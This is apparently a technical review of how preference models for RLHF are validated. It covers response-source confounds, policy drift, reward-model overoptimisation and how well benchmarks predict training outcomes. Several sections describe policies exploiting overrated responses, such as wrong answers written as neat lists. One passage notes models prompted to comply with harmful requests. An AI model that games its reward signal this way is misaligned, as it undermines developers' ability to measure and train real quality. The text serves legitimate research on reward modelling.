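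With s = 1, a margin of 1 and an invented bonus of 0.3, a Llama-based preference model would score 82% if every chosen response came from Llama and every rejected one from other families, and 69% if the sources were swapped. A rival with the same random error and no bonus would score 76% either way. The Llama-based model would therefore score six points higher than the rival in the first case, without being better at judging responses, and seven points lower in the second.

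If Llama wrote both responses, any bonus the preference model gives Llama's writing would raise both scores equally and cancel out. The source of the responses therefore distorts the comparison when it correlates with the label, as when one model writes all the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones.

Mixing the sources removes that link. If each response comes at random from one of eight unrelated families, about 22% of pairs contain exactly one response from a given family. If that family is equally likely to have written the better or the worse response in those pairs, the preference model with the bonus scores 75.9%, almost the same as the other model. Even if the family wrote the better response in 70% of those pairs, the bonus would add only about half a percentage point.

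Malik and colleagues give self-preference as a reason for using a varied pool of models. Their benchmark uses 20 models, but some are related, so the number can overstate the variety. Of the nine models in the factuality pool, two are Llama models and two are Tulu models descended from Llama. Three of the eight in the mathematics pool are Qwen models.

It's unclear whether Llama and Tulu should count as one family. In the self-preference test, Tulu-based preference models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based preference models did, so a shared ancestor doesn't make two models interchangeable. A builder could report accuracy separately for each model that wrote responses, which would show whether a family's preference models are more accurate on that family's responses.

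### One source per prompt

Mixing sources can confound a test of one narrow property. For the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues therefore had one model write all four responses to each prompt, so that the responses would differ mainly in whether they obeyed the prompt's rule.

Suppose that obeying the rule adds 1 point to a response's overall quality. Suppose also that the difference between two responses in the rest of their quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points if different models wrote them and 0.5 points if the same model did. The response that obeys the rule is then better overall in about 75% of mixed-source pairs and 98% of same-source pairs. With mixed sources, a preference model that always chose the better response would be marked wrong on about a quarter of the pairs.

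The writer still varied from prompt to prompt because the team used a pool of five models, so the set doesn't depend on one model's style. Any bonus the preference model gives a particular model family cancels within each prompt.

This design requires one model to produce both good and bad responses to the same prompt, which is hard when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. It also leaves out comparisons between responses from different models. This is a serious gap if the preference model will filter a dataset written by many models, because favoring one model family could change which responses are kept. Using one model instead of several made little difference in the factuality part of RewardBench 2. The choice probably matters most when a response has to satisfy two requirements at once.

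### Strong writers against weak ones

In the RewardBench pairs that compare GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, knowing which model wrote each response is enough to determine the label. A preference model that could tell the two writers apart in 95% of these pairs, but detected nothing else about quality, would score 95%. It would do no better than chance in best-of-N sampling, where one policy writes every candidate.

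Held-out pairs won't reveal that a preference model relies on recognising the stronger writer if the builder made them the same way as the training pairs. Recognising the stronger writer reduces the loss on every training pair, so training strengthens that cue, which then also works on every held-out pair.

Pairs in which the weaker model wrote the better response can show whether a preference model is just picking the stronger writer. If these pairs make up 10% of a set, a preference model that always picks the stronger writer gets 90% overall and 0% on those pairs. A builder should report accuracy on the two kinds of pair separately, because the overall figure can look good despite this failure. In mathematics and code, a program can find such pairs by looking for prompts that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong.

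The safety part of RewardBench 2 shows how a response's writer and its label can become linked unintentionally. Malik and colleagues found that most recent models refused the requests they should refuse, which left too few bad responses. So they widened the pool to 12 models, including some very small ones and dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, which they describe as intentionally low-safety. They also used system prompts to make existing models comply with harmful requests.

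A rejected response in this part is therefore more likely than a chosen one to come from a weak or unsafe model. The system prompts weaken this link somewhat, because models that normally refuse also wrote some of the bad responses. The published list names the models in the pool but doesn't give the number of rejected responses each supplied, so the strength of the link is unknown. The link may not affect scores much here, since a preference model can already tell most of these responses apart by whether they refuse.

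### How training moves the policy

When a preference model is used to train a policy, the policy's responses matter most, and each update changes them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why this change causes errors even with unlimited labelled pairs.

The preference model learns from labelled pairs of the starting policy's responses. No practical model reproduces human judgement exactly, so training favours accuracy on the responses the starting policy writes often over accuracy on rare ones.

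Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more common. Many of them are good, but some are rare responses that the preference model overrates. As these become more common, the preference model scores the policy's responses less accurately, and the next update relies on those scores. The original validation pairs don't change, so the model's accuracy on them stays the same.

A standard result gives the policy that maximises the average score minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₁:

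$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_1(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

A smaller λ lets the policy move further from the starting policy. Suppose the policy gives three kinds of answer to the question about runny yolks. The preference model gives a score of 1 to an answer with the right time, 0 to a plainly written wrong answer, and 3 to a wrong answer written as a neat numbered list. The starting policy seldom writes such lists. The table shows accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer, both from the policy in that column.

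| | Starting policy | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right time | 70% | 73.6% | 38.3% |
| Wrong time, plain text | 28% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong time, numbered list | 2% | 15.5% | 59.7% |
| Average score | 0.76 | 1.20 | 2.17 |
| Pair accuracy on the policy's own answers | 93% | 41% | 3% |

At λ = 1, training has raised the share of right answers from 70% to 74%, but accuracy on the policy's own answers has already fallen to 41%. Fresh pairs would reveal this fault before the share of right answers collapses. The original validation set would not, because it would still give 93% in every column.

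### Correcting the scores as the policy moves

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured such a fall in accuracy directly, but only in a toy task. The policy chose a point on a plane, the true reward had many peaks and dips, and the preference model was a network with four hidden units. The preference model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly as the policy moved, while the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the preference model on the original pairs, reweighted towards the current policy, made it accurate again near that policy. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible.

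In the paper's language experiments, the win rate is the share of the policy's responses that an existing preference model, used as the gold reward, scored above a reference response. When Pythia-1B was trained to summarise Reddit posts, ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 62.9% and three rounds of reweighted retraining reached 73.6%, both averaged over three runs. In five other combinations of model and task, each with a single run, the method beat ordinary training by between 3 and 28 points.

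However, much of the gain may have come from another change. In every round, the method penalised drift from the most recent policy instead of the original one, which let the policy move further from the original. The researchers tested this on a single run of the summarising task. PPO alone had a win rate of 59.6%, PPO with the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without any change to the preference model.

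The other third also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which reduces a ratio of a million to 1.014. The comparison doesn't include a preference model retrained with equal weights, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of retraining.

The overall gain doesn't seem to depend on which gold model is used. When GPT-4.1 nano labelled the training pairs and judged the results, three rounds raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. But win rates reflect everything that changed in training, so they are a poor measure of how much accuracy the original preference model had lost.

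### Four rounds of fresh pairs

Developers can also collect new pairs from the policy as it changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. The team trained a new preference model and optimised a policy against it.

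One study compared three ways of choosing the training pairs: using the newest 1,000, pooling the pairs from every round, or drawing a fixed-size sample from every round. In this comparison, each round of optimisation restarted from the original policy.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero after the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive over the same range with all three choices of pairs, including the newest-only choice, which used no more pairs than the first round. New responses therefore helped even without a larger dataset.

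Pooling every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others, and larger training sets generally reduce overoptimisation. The fixed-size sample gives a fairer comparison. It did slightly better than the newest pairs alone, so a mixture of old and new responses was at least as useful as the same number of new ones.

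Restarting the policy may explain this. Each run began with the original policy's responses and progressed to later kinds, so the preference model had to be accurate throughout. A validation set for such a run should therefore cover several stages of training, not just the last.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the preference model's scores and the gold scores, after standardizing both. The mismatch shrank as the policy's responses came to resemble that round's pairs, then grew again as the policy moved further away. It grew fastest in the first round. So pairs that are on-policy when a round begins can go out of date before it ends.

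The gap between the preference model's scores and the gold scores narrowed over the rounds, but the improvement slowed after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million in the preference models used for this comparison. Gold reward could collapse at a very different point with larger models.

### Three judges for one policy

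The evidence most relevant to validation comes from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model as a judge. The judge reasons in writing about a single solution, then grades it as correct or incorrect. It learns from graded solutions instead of comparison pairs, but its grades serve the same purpose as a preference model's scores when training a policy.

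The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and all the judges started from the much larger Qwen3-32B. The researchers trained one judge on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model at this task, another on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B, and a third on the policy's own solutions. For the main on-policy judge, they sampled 16 solutions per problem, had GPT-OSS-120B label them, and balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect ones.

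Every judge became more accurate on held-out solutions of the kind it had trained on. The researchers then used each judge to train the policy and tested the policy on five sets of competition problems. The last column leaves out one of the five, the 2024 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Judge used to train the policy | Average over five contests | Average without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
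| None (starting policy) | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Untrained judge | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained on the weaker model's solutions | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Trained on the stronger model's solutions | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Trained on the policy's own solutions | 43.4 | 45.9 |

All four judges improved the policy, but the two trained on other models' solutions improved it no more than the untrained judge did, even though training had raised their validation accuracy.

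The advantage of on-policy training over no training is less certain. It is 1.5 points across all five contests but only 0.3 without HMMT 2024. The on-policy judge's lead over the two off-policy judges is steadier, at 2.3 and 3.0 points with that contest and 1.3 without it. In a related experiment where judges could see a reference answer, the on-policy judge beat the untrained one by 2.1 points, or 0.9 without HMMT 2024.

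The validation figures were also hard to compare. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the Llama solutions were the easiest to judge, then the policy's own, then Qwen3-8B's. A judge could therefore have the highest validation accuracy because its test contained the most obvious mistakes. To compare the judges fairly, a developer would need to test them all on the same solutions, preferably the policy's own.

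On-policy training doesn't help every judge. When the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own solutions, its accuracy barely changed. A policy trained with that judge averaged 37.8 on the five contests, compared with 38.8 for a policy trained with the untrained version.

### When fresh pairs are worth collecting

These studies changed the data used to train preference models or judges. None of them tested whether validating on fresh pairs would have picked the better preference model in advance, though it is reasonable to expect that it would. Wen and colleagues found little advantage in testing on the policy's own responses, but they used only responses it generated before training.

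How often a developer needs new pairs depends on the intended use. For best-of-N sampling, one set of the policy's responses remains on-policy until the developer replaces the policy or its prompts change. A long reinforcement learning run needs several sets.

Labels are usually the main expense. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% between two stages takes about 560 labelled pairs per stage, if the samples are separate and the fall must equal two standard errors. Ten stages would need about 5,600 labels. Another language model could supply them cheaply, but it may favour text from models in its own family.

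A developer can save labels by scheduling tests based on how far the policy has moved. If the policy's KL divergence from the last tested version is small, another set of pairs will probably add little. KL divergence is only a rough guide, because a small overall change can still make common a response that the preference model badly overrates.

Fresh pairs also make results harder to compare. If one team reports 75% accuracy on its policy's responses and another reports 80% on a different policy's, the second team's pairs may just have been easier. The same problem arises within a single training run. Suppose random errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true quality of the policy's responses has a standard deviation of 1. The earlier formula gives an accuracy of 85% on random pairs. If training makes the responses more alike and halves the spread of quality, accuracy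 falls to 75%, even though the preference model's errors are no larger.

Keeping a fixed public set of pairs alongside the fresh one helps because the fixed set allows comparisons between teams, while the fresh set is closer to the intended use. A team can check whether retraining helped by scoring the same fresh pairs with the old and new preference models, so that changes in the pairs' difficulty don't affect the result.

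A policy may also produce too few useful contrasts. If it answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that two samples include one right and one wrong answer is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 50%, but 9.5% when p is 95% and 3.9% when p is 2%. Average accuracy can hide this problem. A policy that always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the other half has an average accuracy of 50% but produces no such pairs.

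Malik and colleagues needed a model to write 16 responses per prompt for their best-of-N tests. They tried three well-trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the tests didn't clearly separate the preference models. They chose an earlier Tulu model, from before its preference training, because its responses varied more in quality. This made the tests more informative, but the results may not apply to stronger policies.

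Sampling more responses per prompt can produce some pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time, 16 samples include at least one of each 56% of the time. At 99%, this falls to 15%. As in PPE, though, the result then applies only to prompts the policy answers inconsistently.

Where no program can check the answers, the difficulty appears as narrow margins between the responses' scores. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that responses become more alike late in training and that preference models often give them nearly identical scores. The researchers made training pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. This method keeps training supplied with pairs, but it can't be used for validation because the labels come from the preference model under test.

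Another remedy is to pair the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version, which should give wider margins. But if the newer response is usually better, the source of a response again predicts the label, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca. A preference model could then score well by recognising patterns that the policy picked up during training. To show whether this was happening, the set would need enough pairs in which the older version's response was better.

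## How well scores on chosen pairs predict results in use

The direct way to check a validation set is to score several preference models on it, use each one in practice, and see whether the higher-scoring models gave better results. Such a study has one data point per preference model, so a test with 10,000 pairs and nine preference models has only nine points. Each point may require training a policy, which takes so much compute that most studies of training are small. Studies of best-of-N can be much larger.

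### Best-of-N

Malik and colleagues compared 113 preference models on prompts from seven existing evaluations of mathematics, coding, reasoning, trivia, instruction following and chat. An early version of Tulu 3 8B generated 16 responses to each prompt. For each preference model, the team treated the response it rated highest as Tulu's answer to each prompt and graded it. Across the preference models, the average grade had a correlation of 0.87 with the score on RewardBench 2.

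Of the benchmark's parts, Factuality had the highest correlation with the average grade, and the mathematics part predicted results in both mathematics and coding well. Focus and Ties predicted less well. According to the team, this is because none of the seven evaluations directly needs the skills those two parts test, so a low correlation doesn't make them useless.

The team chose a weak policy so that its 16 responses would vary in quality, and the result depends on that choice. With stronger policies, a preference model's results on one evaluation no longer predicted its results on the others well, so no single benchmark score could predict all seven sets of results. The 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that often fails and often succeeds on the same prompt, and a developer with a stronger policy should expect a lower figure.

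Zhou and colleagues also found a positive relationship between benchmark scores and best-of-N results. The relationship was stronger for their benchmark, RMB, than for RewardBench, and stronger for RMB's lists of several responses than for its pairs. The stronger result for lists is consistent with how best-of-N works, since the selected response has to beat every other candidate.

### PPO

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their own preference models to train policies with PPO, always starting from the same early Tulu model. They measured each policy by its average score on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1.

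| Preference models | Number | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training data including Tulu's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 76.2–85.9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 87.1–88.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 88.6–89.3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 21.9–67.9 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

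The three Llama-based models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy. One preference model trained on flipped labels scored 42.0 on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it reached 56.4, matching the best policy trained with a Llama-based model.

Choosing a model by its score on other benchmarks would have led to similarly poor choices. RewardBench ranks all five models in the second and third rows above all nine in the first, although each of the nine produced a better policy. A Llama-based model also ranks first on RM-Bench and on PPE's correctness test. On PPE's human votes, a Llama-based model ties for first with a Tulu-based one.

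Some of the preference models differ in only one listed respect, which helps to separate the causes. Two models with the Tulu base, Tulu's data and identical settings led to policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. With a Llama base and the same data and settings, the policy scored 56.4, 3 to 4 points below the first two. With the Tulu base but only Skywork's data, it scored 58.5, 1 to 2 points below them. Malik and colleagues attribute this smaller loss to Skywork's prompts, which differ from those used for PPO.

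The two identically trained models also give a rough idea of the noise. Their policies differ by 0.8 points, two-thirds of the range across all nine policies, so the order of the nine may be mostly due to chance.

The team concludes that a preference model should share the policy's lineage, meaning the sequence of models it descends from. Two of the nine successful models were built on a later Tulu model, so the match doesn't have to be exact. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wasn't close enough, even though it and Tulu 3 8B descend from the same Llama base model.

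The drop is large, but it is limited evidence for a general rule because every run started from the same policy and only one other base was tried. The drop could instead come from something peculiar to preference models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Repeating the comparison with Llama as the policy would help test whether lineage is the cause. If it is, the Llama-based preference models should do better than the Tulu-based ones. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't close the gap, so that setting is probably not the cause.

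The reported scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, across several training settings. This is a reasonable way to measure how good a policy each preference model can produce. But it leaves out how far the policy declined after that checkpoint, and a developer who can't measure true quality during training wouldn't know when to stop.

### What "off-policy" means in these results

Malik and colleagues call the five models in the second and third rows "off-policy", referring to the preference model's base and the prompts it was trained on. Elsewhere, the word describes who wrote the responses in a pair. The PPO experiment didn't test whether on-policy validation pairs would have predicted the drop.

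The best-of-16 results give some reason for doubt. The responses came from the same policy that PPO started from, and the Llama-based models were the best of all 17 at choosing among them. The prompts differed from those in PPO training, so this isn't a perfect test, but a validation set built from the starting policy's responses could easily have ranked the Llama-based models first.

Pairs collected later in training might have predicted results better, because PPO may have led the policy to responses that these models overrate. Alternatively, the models' scores may have varied too little across the policy's typical responses, which would slow learning however accurate the models were. A developer could check for both problems in a short trial run by labelling some of the policy's new responses and measuring the spread of their scores.

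The paper's practical advice is to copy the recipe of a high-scoring preference model instead of downloading the model. One comparison supports this. The recipe behind the two top scorers led to policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8 when the preference model was based on Llama, and 60.4 when it was based on Tulu. But a Tulu-based preference model with a less successful recipe, which scored 12 points lower on the benchmark, led to a policy that scored 60.7. Copying the recipe with Tulu as the base avoided the lower policy scores seen with Llama, but it didn't produce a better policy than the ordinary alternatives.

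### Other reinforcement learning runs

Studies with other preference models also found that a general benchmark can predict results in use poorly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares preference models of different sizes by how well the policies trained with them did on ArenaHard, a chat evaluation. Higher RewardBench scores didn't reliably lead to better results. Size was a better predictor, even after the results were adjusted for the style of the answers. The 7-billion-parameter model tended to push the policy towards longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model also led to a policy about 3% more accurate on a mathematics competition, but the choice of model made almost no difference in coding.

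*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 preference models to train policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark.

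The starting policy was again the early Tulu model. The preference models had various bases, so scores can still be related to results in use when the bases are mixed. Both this comparison and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* support using a test that resembles the intended use. Neither shows the effect of the response source alone, because their tests also differ in other ways.

### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

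Frick and colleagues had people judge the policies, whereas the studies above used existing evaluations. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampled 16 responses from it for each of 8,000 prompts, and scored all the responses with nine preference models. For each preference model, they built a set of training pairs in which the chosen response was the one the model scored highest and the rejected response came from a random rank in that model's ordering. They used the same random ranks for every preference model. They then trained one policy on each set with DPO.

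Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the nine policies and some untrained models over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes. The policies scored from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10. On Arena's scale, this 44-point difference means the best policy would win about 56% of its contests with the worst. The untrained starting model scored 1178, and four of the nine preference models produced policies that did no better.

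Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these scores best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the pairs with checkable answers predicted them less well, which makes sense because voters don't only reward correctness. The correlation with RewardBench was negative.

The final scores had almost no relationship with how well the preference models reproduced the human ranking of PPE's 20 language models, even though that ranking averages over many votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but the model agreed with only 57% of individual votes, the lowest figure of the nine, and its policy scored 1173. DPO uses decisions about individual responses, so errors that cancel out in an average over thousands of responses still end up in the training pairs. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, which summarises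 the project, suggests using accuracy to choose a model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing language models.

A preference model's weakest category seemed to matter more than its average. The team put accuracy in six categories of prompt, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used each model's lower results across the categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the preference model is weak. This is a plausible concern for PPO, where the policy keeps searching for high scores, but there was less to exploit in this experiment because the preference model only chose among 16 existing responses.

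### What nine points can support

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation r is Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The value z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of preference models. For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.22 and 0.95. The correlation is probably real, but it could be weak or nearly perfect. The increase from 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to establish with nine models.

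Recalculating from the published figures gives a correlation of 0.71 between the Arena scores and accuracy on all the human votes, a little below the reported value. Without Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, two of the nine preference models, the correlation falls to 0.28. Some of the same researchers had helped to develop the Athene models, which came first and second in both accuracy and final scores. The evidence for ranking the other seven models by accuracy is therefore slight. This is no reason to discard the Athene models, since good models should come top on both measures.

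Trying many measures also makes a high correlation more likely to appear by chance. If 20 measures were independent of each other and of the outcome, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one reached a correlation of 0.77 with nine models. The team compared more than 20 combinations of measure and category. Many overlap, so the actual chance is hard to calculate, but the highest correlation in a large set would usually be lower if the experiment were repeated.

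More votes wouldn't solve this problem, because error in the Arena scores accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between the nine policies. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.1 either side of 0.77 would take about 65 preference models, each with its own trained policy.

Human votes may also favour longer responses, which would limit them as a measure of quality. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was the best of the nine at recognising the winner when voters had preferred the shorter response, with 63% correct, but its policy came last. Across all nine, accuracy on those votes correlated with the Arena scores at about −0.36. With so few models this could be chance, but a tendency among voters to reward length would explain it. After the team adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the human votes fell slightly, while those with the correctness pairs stayed the same. A developer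 who doesn't want longer answers shouldn't treat the unadjusted Arena scores as the truth.

### Personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each prompt comes with a list of points that matter to the user who wrote it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response that addressed these points and a rejected response that deliberately avoided them. People rated both highly for general quality. On the user's points, the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

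The team then used six preference models with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy. Another language model judged whether the resulting answers addressed each user's points. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judged results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call these correlations strong and their benchmark a faithful predictor. The benchmark did predict results better than two earlier personalised test sets, whose correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

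Six models are too few to support the stronger description. If the benchmark ranked the models at random, its ranking would match the results at least this well about a third of the time for best-of-16 and a quarter of the time for PPO. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area, and concludes that the rankings are robust. Those intervals show that a model's accuracy would change little with new pairs, but not that the relationship would hold with six different preference models.

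The paper also reports that the benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-16 on NDCG, a ranking measure that gives most of its weight to the top of the list. The benchmark correctly ranked InternLM2-7B-Reward first, which alone nearly guarantees a high score. NDCG would still be 0.90 if the other five models were in exactly reverse order.

The benchmark ranking was most wrong about InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, which came last, with accuracies of 49% to 59%, but second in both uses. The pairs may have been a poor match for the task. Gemini wrote them with induced differences and a wide margin on the user's own points, while the preference models chose among the natural responses of a far weaker policy. Before any selection or training, that policy's answers earned only 14% of the available credit.

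The PPO results were also unstable. The team used no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on questions about society. Training with two of the six preference models made the policy worse than it was at the start. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would show how much the ranking changes.

### Narrow ranges and flat outcomes

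A test can predict well across all preference models and poorly among the ones a developer is considering. Suppose results rise in a straight line with validation score, with the same amount of scatter everywhere. If a smaller group of models has u times the spread in scores of the full group, the correlation r becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.87 would fall to 0.40 in a group with a quarter of the spread. The test would be just as informative about a ten-point difference as before, but the group would contain few differences that large.

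Malik and colleagues used 17 preference models for PPO. Across all 17, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and result in best-of-16 sampling is 0.92. Leaving out the three trained on flipped labels cuts the spread of scores to 36% of what it was, and the correlation falls to 0.66, close to the 0.64 predicted by the range-restriction formula.

With PPO, the correlation across all 17 preference models is 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad models, the same formula predicts 0.35, but the actual correlation is −0.72. Under the formula's assumptions, narrowing the range should weaken a positive correlation but can't reverse it. The reversal comes from the five models with a different base or different training prompts, which scored well but gave poor results in training. The overall correlation hides this reversal because it includes the three bad models.

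Frick and colleagues deliberately chose popular, recent models with high RewardBench scores, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. This narrow range made sense for a demanding test, but it means the negative correlation with RewardBench is weak evidence of how that benchmark would rank a more varied group. The correlation does suggest that small score differences near the top of the leaderboard were a poor guide to results in use.

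A different problem arises when policies perform about equally well whichever preference model was used to train them. The nine Tulu-based preference models trained on Tulu's data had RewardBench 2 scores spanning 19 points, but their policies' scores spanned only 1.2 points. The correlation was about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. A policy trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, in the middle of the policies' range, so the limit may have come from the data, the policy or the nine tasks. If all adequate preference models reach the same limit, testing a wider range of them wouldn't raise the correlation. It also wouldn't matter much which one the developer chose, at least by this measure of quality.

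Sometimes models score so similarly on a test that it barely distinguishes them. *R-Align* (2026) studied preference models that write out their reasoning before choosing. On one benchmark, their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of training. A measure that also took the quality of the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95. The new measure may capture something important, but the accuracies were so close together that it was easier to find a better predictor. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, nearly half of that three-point range. Testing all the models on the same pairs removes only part of this error.

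A correlation also doesn't measure what developers usually want to know, which is what happens if they use the top scorer. The table gives both the correlation and that result. The intervals use Fisher's method and are very rough with only six models.

| Use | Test | Preference models | Correlation | 95% interval | Top scorer's place in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 | 17 | 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.97 | 1st |
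| PPO | RewardBench 2 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 | 15th |
| DPO | PPE human votes | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 | 1st |
| Best-of-16, personalised | Personalized RewardBench | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 | 1st |
| PPO, personalised | Personalized RewardBench | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 | 1st |

Taking the top scorer led to a very bad choice when the correlation was 0.72, and to the best available choice when it was 0.26. The personalised result isn't strong evidence either, since a random pick from six would be right one time in six. But a study is more useful to someone who has to choose if it reports the quality lost by taking the top scorer as well as the correlation.

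### Choosing data across prompts

In all the uses described so far, the preference model compares responses to the same prompt. If a developer filters a dataset by keeping the highest-scoring responses overall, the model must also compare responses to different prompts, such as one about eggs and one about tax law.

Pair accuracy can't measure how well a model compares responses across prompts, because adding the same amount to every score for one prompt doesn't change the gaps between those scores. For example, two answers about eggs might have true qualities of 9 and 8, and two about tax law might have qualities of 5 and 3. If the model ranks both pairs correctly but adds 10 to every tax score, the two highest-scoring responses are both tax answers. Their average quality is 4, instead of the 8.5 that the egg answers would have given. No choice of margin or response source would reveal this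 fault as long as both responses in each pair answer the same prompt.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes measuring selection directly. Its test pools responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, and reports the average human rating of the responses kept. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

To see whether the two can disagree, the researchers trained preference models on ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, with four responses to each prompt. One version learned to match the ratings themselves. Another learned only how the ratings differed among responses to the same prompt, so its training did not fix the average score for a prompt. Both versions had 1.7 billion parameters and the same training data, and the researchers trained each with five random seeds.

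The version trained only on differences had higher pair accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version selected the top 30% of responses to new prompts, the responses chosen by the differences-only version were rated 0.118 points lower on average (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). Models with 0.6 billion parameters gave a similar result, and at both sizes the differences-only version's selections were rated lower for every seed. In a related test, six publicly available preference models beat random selection by 0.37 to 0.50 points, so a loss of 0.118 is substantial.

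A control supports the explanation. The researchers trained another version on the full ratings after shuffling the average ratings among the prompts. It also selected worse responses than the version with the correct averages, by 0.111 points at the larger size. Having a target for each prompt's average was therefore not enough if the target was wrong.

They also changed the scores of existing preference models without retraining them. For each prompt, they collected 12 extra responses and subtracted their average score from every candidate's score. This leaves all comparisons within a prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. In the worst case, half of the selected responses were replaced, with an average rating of 3.31 for those removed and 2.65 for their replacements.

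These models' main weakness was in comparing prompts. Dividing the places among prompts as well as possible, while keeping each model's order within prompts, would have gained 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the order within prompts after that would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06, so improving pair accuracy for this use would address the smaller part of the problem.

How much this matters depends on the ratings and on the purpose of the filter. Differences between prompts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings in the main dataset, but almost none in its successor, HelpSteer2. Selecting by score also favours prompts that already have good answers, which a developer who needs training data on difficult prompts may not want. Taking a fixed number of responses from each prompt avoids comparing responses to different prompts, so ordinary pairs are then a suitable test.

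Many filters mix the two kinds of comparison. The filter for LLM-jp-4, for example, required a prompt's best response to reach a minimum score and to beat the worst response by a minimum margin. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores could change whether it passes the first rule, but not the second. Fixed thresholds can also keep a different share of responses on new data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of their main dataset. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

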